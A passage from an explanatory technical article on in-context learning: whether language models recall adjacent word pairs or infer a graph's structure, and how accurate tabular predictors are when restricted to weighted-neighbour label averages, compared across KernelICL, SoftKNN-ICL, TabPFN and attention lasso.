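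As this explanation predicts, removing the previous-token heads disrupted the grid pattern in Llama, but removing the induction heads did not. The explanation does not show why the pattern appears only late in the walk, since previous-token heads work from the start.

Park and colleagues considered copying and rejected it because accuracy rose more slowly than it would if the model answered perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. The slower rise rules out perfect recall but not gradual recall. If an induction head keeps some attention on the first token, as the heads in Gao and Gao's experiments did, its influence grows as matching pairs accumulate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies the same task and uses reference lines for copying more cautiously, only to mark when copying becomes possible.

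The grid pattern may still contribute to the predictions. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three directions that held most of the pattern lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. However, the three grid directions also help to distinguish one word from another, which an induction head must do to find a match, so the drop doesn't establish that the model uses the layout of the grid.

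### A test that separates the two explanations

The two explanations differ on words that are neighbours on the grid but never appear next to each other in the walk. Suppose a walk never steps directly between "apple" and "bird", in either direction, but covers the rest of the grid. The other steps still determine where both words belong. A model that has inferred the grid could therefore predict "bird" after "apple", but recall of adjacent pairs would not support that prediction.

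Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran a related test on four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. After a walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule that moved two places down the grid, a step that never occurs in the walk. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models applied the rule correctly to a new word about 40% of the time. This is well above chance for 16 words, so they may have used some of the grid's structure, although chaining two remembered pairs would also raise accuracy. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

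The models also did poorly at naming a valid neighbour when formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, even though their vectors still reflected the graph's structure. Pair recall predicts this, because an induction head matches the current token, which is no longer a word from the walk.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B uses both methods. They paired walks on a grid with walks on a ring that ended at the same word, then copied the final token's internal vector from one prompt into the other. Doing this in late layers almost fully transferred the preference for the first graph's neighbours. It also raised the scores of neighbours that had never followed the word in the second prompt, which they take as evidence that the model represents the graph as a whole.

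But those pairs could have occurred in the first prompt. A walk of 1,400 words on a 4 × 4 grid takes each possible step about 29 times on average, so induction heads may have retrieved the neighbours before the researchers copied the vector. In another experiment, which partly avoids this problem, they added a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring walks, to the model's vectors. This moved predictions about 45% of the way from the ring to the grid, but had much less effect on pairs missing from the prompt.

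Pair recall therefore explains most of the accuracy on this task. Some evidence suggests that the model also infers the graph, but that evidence is incomplete. Repeating the copying experiment with the same pairs missing from both walks would show whether the model can predict neighbours it could not have recalled.

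## How accurate are predictors built to use only weighted neighbours?

It is hard to tell from a model's predictions whether it copies, averages or infers a rule. Another approach is to build the neighbourhood account into a model and measure how well it predicts. A designer can require the last step of an in-context predictor to be a weighted average of the demonstrations' labels, with no negative weights, and leave the earlier layers free to compute the weights in any way. The weights then show how much each label contributed to the last step. Comparing this model with one that has an ordinary output layer shows how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

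Researchers have tried this mainly on tables, using transformers such as TabPFN. These models train on millions of synthetic tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. Given a real table, the model uses the labelled rows as demonstrations and predicts a new row's label in a single pass. The first TabPFN suited tables of up to 1,000 rows, and the version described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) handles a million. On standard benchmarks, such models now outperform gradient-boosted trees, which were the default method for tables for decades.

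### Soft nearest neighbours

In *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer, SoftKNN-ICL, on 24.6 million synthetic tables. The transformer turns every row into a vector and weights the labelled rows by a softmax over their learned dot products with the query, so it computes a new measure of similarity for each table. On two-dimensional test data, it put most of its weight on a few points where the nearby labels agreed and spread the weight more widely where they were noisy, so its effective bandwidth varied from query to query.

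The predictor was tested on 30 classification datasets with at most 2,000 rows each. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Rows used | Ordinary k-NN | SoftKNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| 10 | – | 0.861 |
| All | – | 0.880 |

The closest unrestricted model, TabForestPFN, learned from the same kind of synthetic tables and scored 0.882, while TabPFN scored 0.886. The restriction therefore lowered the score very little as long as every row could contribute. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted rows lowered it by about 0.02, to below that of a random forest (0.871). Some of that drop may come from truncating the weights of a model that had learned to use all of them.

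### In-context kernel regression

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, which replaces the output network of a pretrained model, TabICL, with a kernel. In TabICL the labelled rows carry their labels and the query does not, so a query identical to a labelled row still gets a different vector, and the distance between the two vectors is a poor measure of how similar the rows are. Ordinary attention can ignore this problem, but KernelICL has to correct it. It does so by passing the labelled rows through the last stage a second time, as if they were queries, so that identical rows get identical vectors.

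A learned matrix transforms these vectors, and one of three kernels compares them. The dot-product kernel is the one used in softmax attention, the Gaussian kernel uses distance, and the k-NN kernel weights the $k$ nearest rows equally. Miftachov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 320,000 synthetic tables. For each real dataset, they chose the bandwidth or $k$ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on rows held out from the training data.

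They evaluated it on 55 datasets with two classes and between 645 and 109,099 rows. To see how concentrated the weights were, they used perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Big),$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ rows share the weight equally. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.8. The last column divides perplexity by the number of labelled rows:

| Last step | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
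|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output network, same fine-tuning | 82.91 | – |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88 | 28.8 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87 | 28.6 |
| k-NN, $k$ chosen per dataset | 82.79 | 11.9 |
| k-NN, $k = 5$ | 81.28 | 0.28 |

The model in the first row is the right baseline because it differs from the others only in its last step. Compared with it, the neighbour form with a tuned kernel lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points. The original TabICL reached 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged its predictions over 32 versions of each table, so fine-tuning and the lack of averaging lowered accuracy more than the kernel did.

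Miftachov and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between KernelICL and the unrestricted models. This is weaker evidence, because the same test also showed no significant difference between the Gaussian version and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that was 1.4 points less accurate on average.

### Accuracy against readable weights

A relative perplexity of 28.6% means that, in a table with 1,000 labelled rows, the weights are as spread out as equal weights on about 286 rows, which is too many to check by hand. Limiting the vote to five rows makes each prediction easy to inspect but lowers accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the ordinary output network, leaving it close to CatBoost's 81.5%. At comparable levels of sparsity, k-NN on the learned vectors was about five points more accurate than k-NN on the raw features, so most of the benefit came from the learned distance.

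With five neighbours each, KernelICL correctly classified 75.3% of the 154 test patients in a diabetes dataset and ordinary k-NN 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours matched the query more closely on glucose and body-mass index, which are known risk factors, than on insulin and skin thickness. Ordinary k-NN did not favour the risk factors.

Counting all neighbours equally limits accuracy, even when they are the right neighbours. *Localized TabICLv2* (2026) reports that a transformer given only rows retrieved for their closeness to the query outperformed a k-NN majority vote on 37 of 38 datasets.

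### A label average in a leading model

TabPFN-3, one of the most accurate table models, also averages labels as its last step in classification. It scores the query against every labelled row with several attention heads, then weights the labels by those scores. Prior Labs calls this "soft nearest-neighbor retrieval" and credits Koshil and colleagues among its inspirations. It used this step to handle many classes, because an ordinary output layer has a fixed number of outputs, while a label average has as many as there are distinct labels. When TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026, it was the most accurate single-pass model on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Its successor, introduced in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), keeps the same last step and ranked first on TabArena in September.

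These rankings show that a model using a label average can reach the highest accuracy. They do not show how much the average reduces accuracy, if at all, because TabPFN-3 also introduced many other changes. The rankings also apply only to classification. The regression version of TabPFN-3 has a different output step, and Prior Labs gives a simple example in which it extrapolates beyond its data, which a label average cannot do.

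### Refitting a model around each query

The weights can also serve to fit a function near the query. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, propose a statistical method that borrows this idea from attention but uses no transformer. Their "attention lasso" works as follows:

1. Fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to the labelled rows.
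2. Score the similarity of the query to each row by the share of trees in which the two end up in the same leaf, and turn the scores into weights $w_i$ with a softmax.
3. Find the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise $\sum_i w_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$. The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero.
4. Blend the prediction with that of a single lasso fitted to all rows, in a proportion chosen by cross-validation.

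Unlike a plain distance, the similarity in step 2 depends on the outputs. Suppose the output jumps when the first feature passes 5 and ignores the second feature. The points (4.9, 0) and (5.1, 0) are 0.2 apart, but most trees will put them in different leaves. The points (5.1, 0) and (9, 40) are about 40 apart, but they will often share a leaf because splitting them does not improve the predictions.

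The neighbourhoods are wide by default. The scores run from 0 to 1, so the softmax gives a row that always shares the query's leaf at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of one that never does. Users can narrow the neighbourhoods by dividing the scores by a number below 1, which concentrates the weight on the rows with the highest scores.

On 12 regression datasets, attention lasso had a lower squared error than the ordinary lasso on 11, and it was the best of all the methods tested on four. Attention lasso learns which rows are similar and fits a line instead of averaging outputs, and the results allow the two effects to be roughly separated. A random forest predicts with a weighted average of outputs, giving more weight to rows that share leaves with the query, so it differs from k-NN mainly in its learned similarity. The forest did better than k-NN on 11 datasets and equally well on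 the other, although differences in the features' units may also have hurt k-NN. Attention lasso did better than the forest on eight of the 12. On a dataset of stock portfolios, its error was 60% below the ordinary lasso's, while the forest's was 16% above the lasso's and k-NN's was about three times the lasso's. Learning the similarity helped more consistently than replacing the average with a fit, but the fit sometimes made a large difference.

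*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) combines local fitting with a table transformer. Its method uses the vectors of TabICLv2, the successor to TabICL, to choose neighbours, then fits a linear correction to a shared linear model. Over 386 classification tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. The linear models learn to reproduce the transformer's predicted probabilities, so this difference mostly measures how well a local rule can imitate the transformer.

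### What near-equal accuracy can establish

For classification, requiring the prediction to be a weighted average of labels rules out very little. Suppose an unrestricted model gives a query a probability of 0.8 for class 1, and the table has 40 rows of class 1 and 60 of class 0. Weights of 0.02 on each class 1 row and about 0.0033 on each class 0 row give the same 0.8. Any probability can be written this way if both classes appear in the table. KernelICL's weights must also come from a simple kernel, but flexible earlier layers can arrange the vectors so that the kernel gives suitable weights. KernelICL's accuracy therefore shows that a neighbour average is sufficient once the model has learned good features, but not that an unrestricted model makes its predictions that way.

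Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined what unrestricted models do by applying simple rules to their internal vectors and attention weights. The table gives accuracy over 49 classification datasets:

| Model | Own predictions | Vote weighted by attention | Five nearest rows | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 |
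| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 |

TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention uniform in the layer that supplies the weights, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, so the model depends on that attention. The attention-weighted vote fails for TabICLv2, which they describe as choosing the class with the nearest average vector. But a five-nearest-neighbour rule is equally accurate on the same vectors, so accuracy can't distinguish the two rules. Biloš and colleagues report that the simple rules ranked in the same order for all three released versions of TabICL, the family KernelICL builds on. KernelICL may therefore match TabICL's accuracy by a different method.

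Many simple rules work once the vectors separate the classes, and producing such vectors is the harder task. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate classifier to the vectors at each of TabPFN-3's 24 in-context layers. Accuracy rose from 82.2% near the start to 85.6% at the end, so the vectors held much of the information about class long before the final vote.

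The labels also help to determine the vectors. In ordinary kernel regression, the weights depend only on the inputs. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested whether this holds for five table models on regression, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Changing one label altered the influence of another in all five models on all four datasets. For example, a model estimating a house price might give little weight to one unusually high sale, but more if neighbouring houses also sold for more. Rules with fixed weights were still a fair approximation, explaining a median of 72% of the variation in predictions when the researchers redrew the labels from the same task.

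Nguyen and colleagues point out that KernelICL also computes its vectors from the features and labels together. Its weights therefore don't capture a row's full influence. If all weights stayed fixed, changing the label of a row with weight 0.1 from 0 to 1 would raise the prediction by 0.1. But the change can also move the other vectors and alter every weight. A row with almost no weight could still affect which rows count as near.

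The weights also don't explain the learned distance. They can identify the five patients behind a diagnosis, but they don't show why the network treated those patients as similar to the new one. Comparing the neighbours' glucose levels gives a clue, but it only describes the selection after the network has made it. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their method, whose coefficients show how each feature contributes to the final score but not how the features determined which neighbours the model selected.
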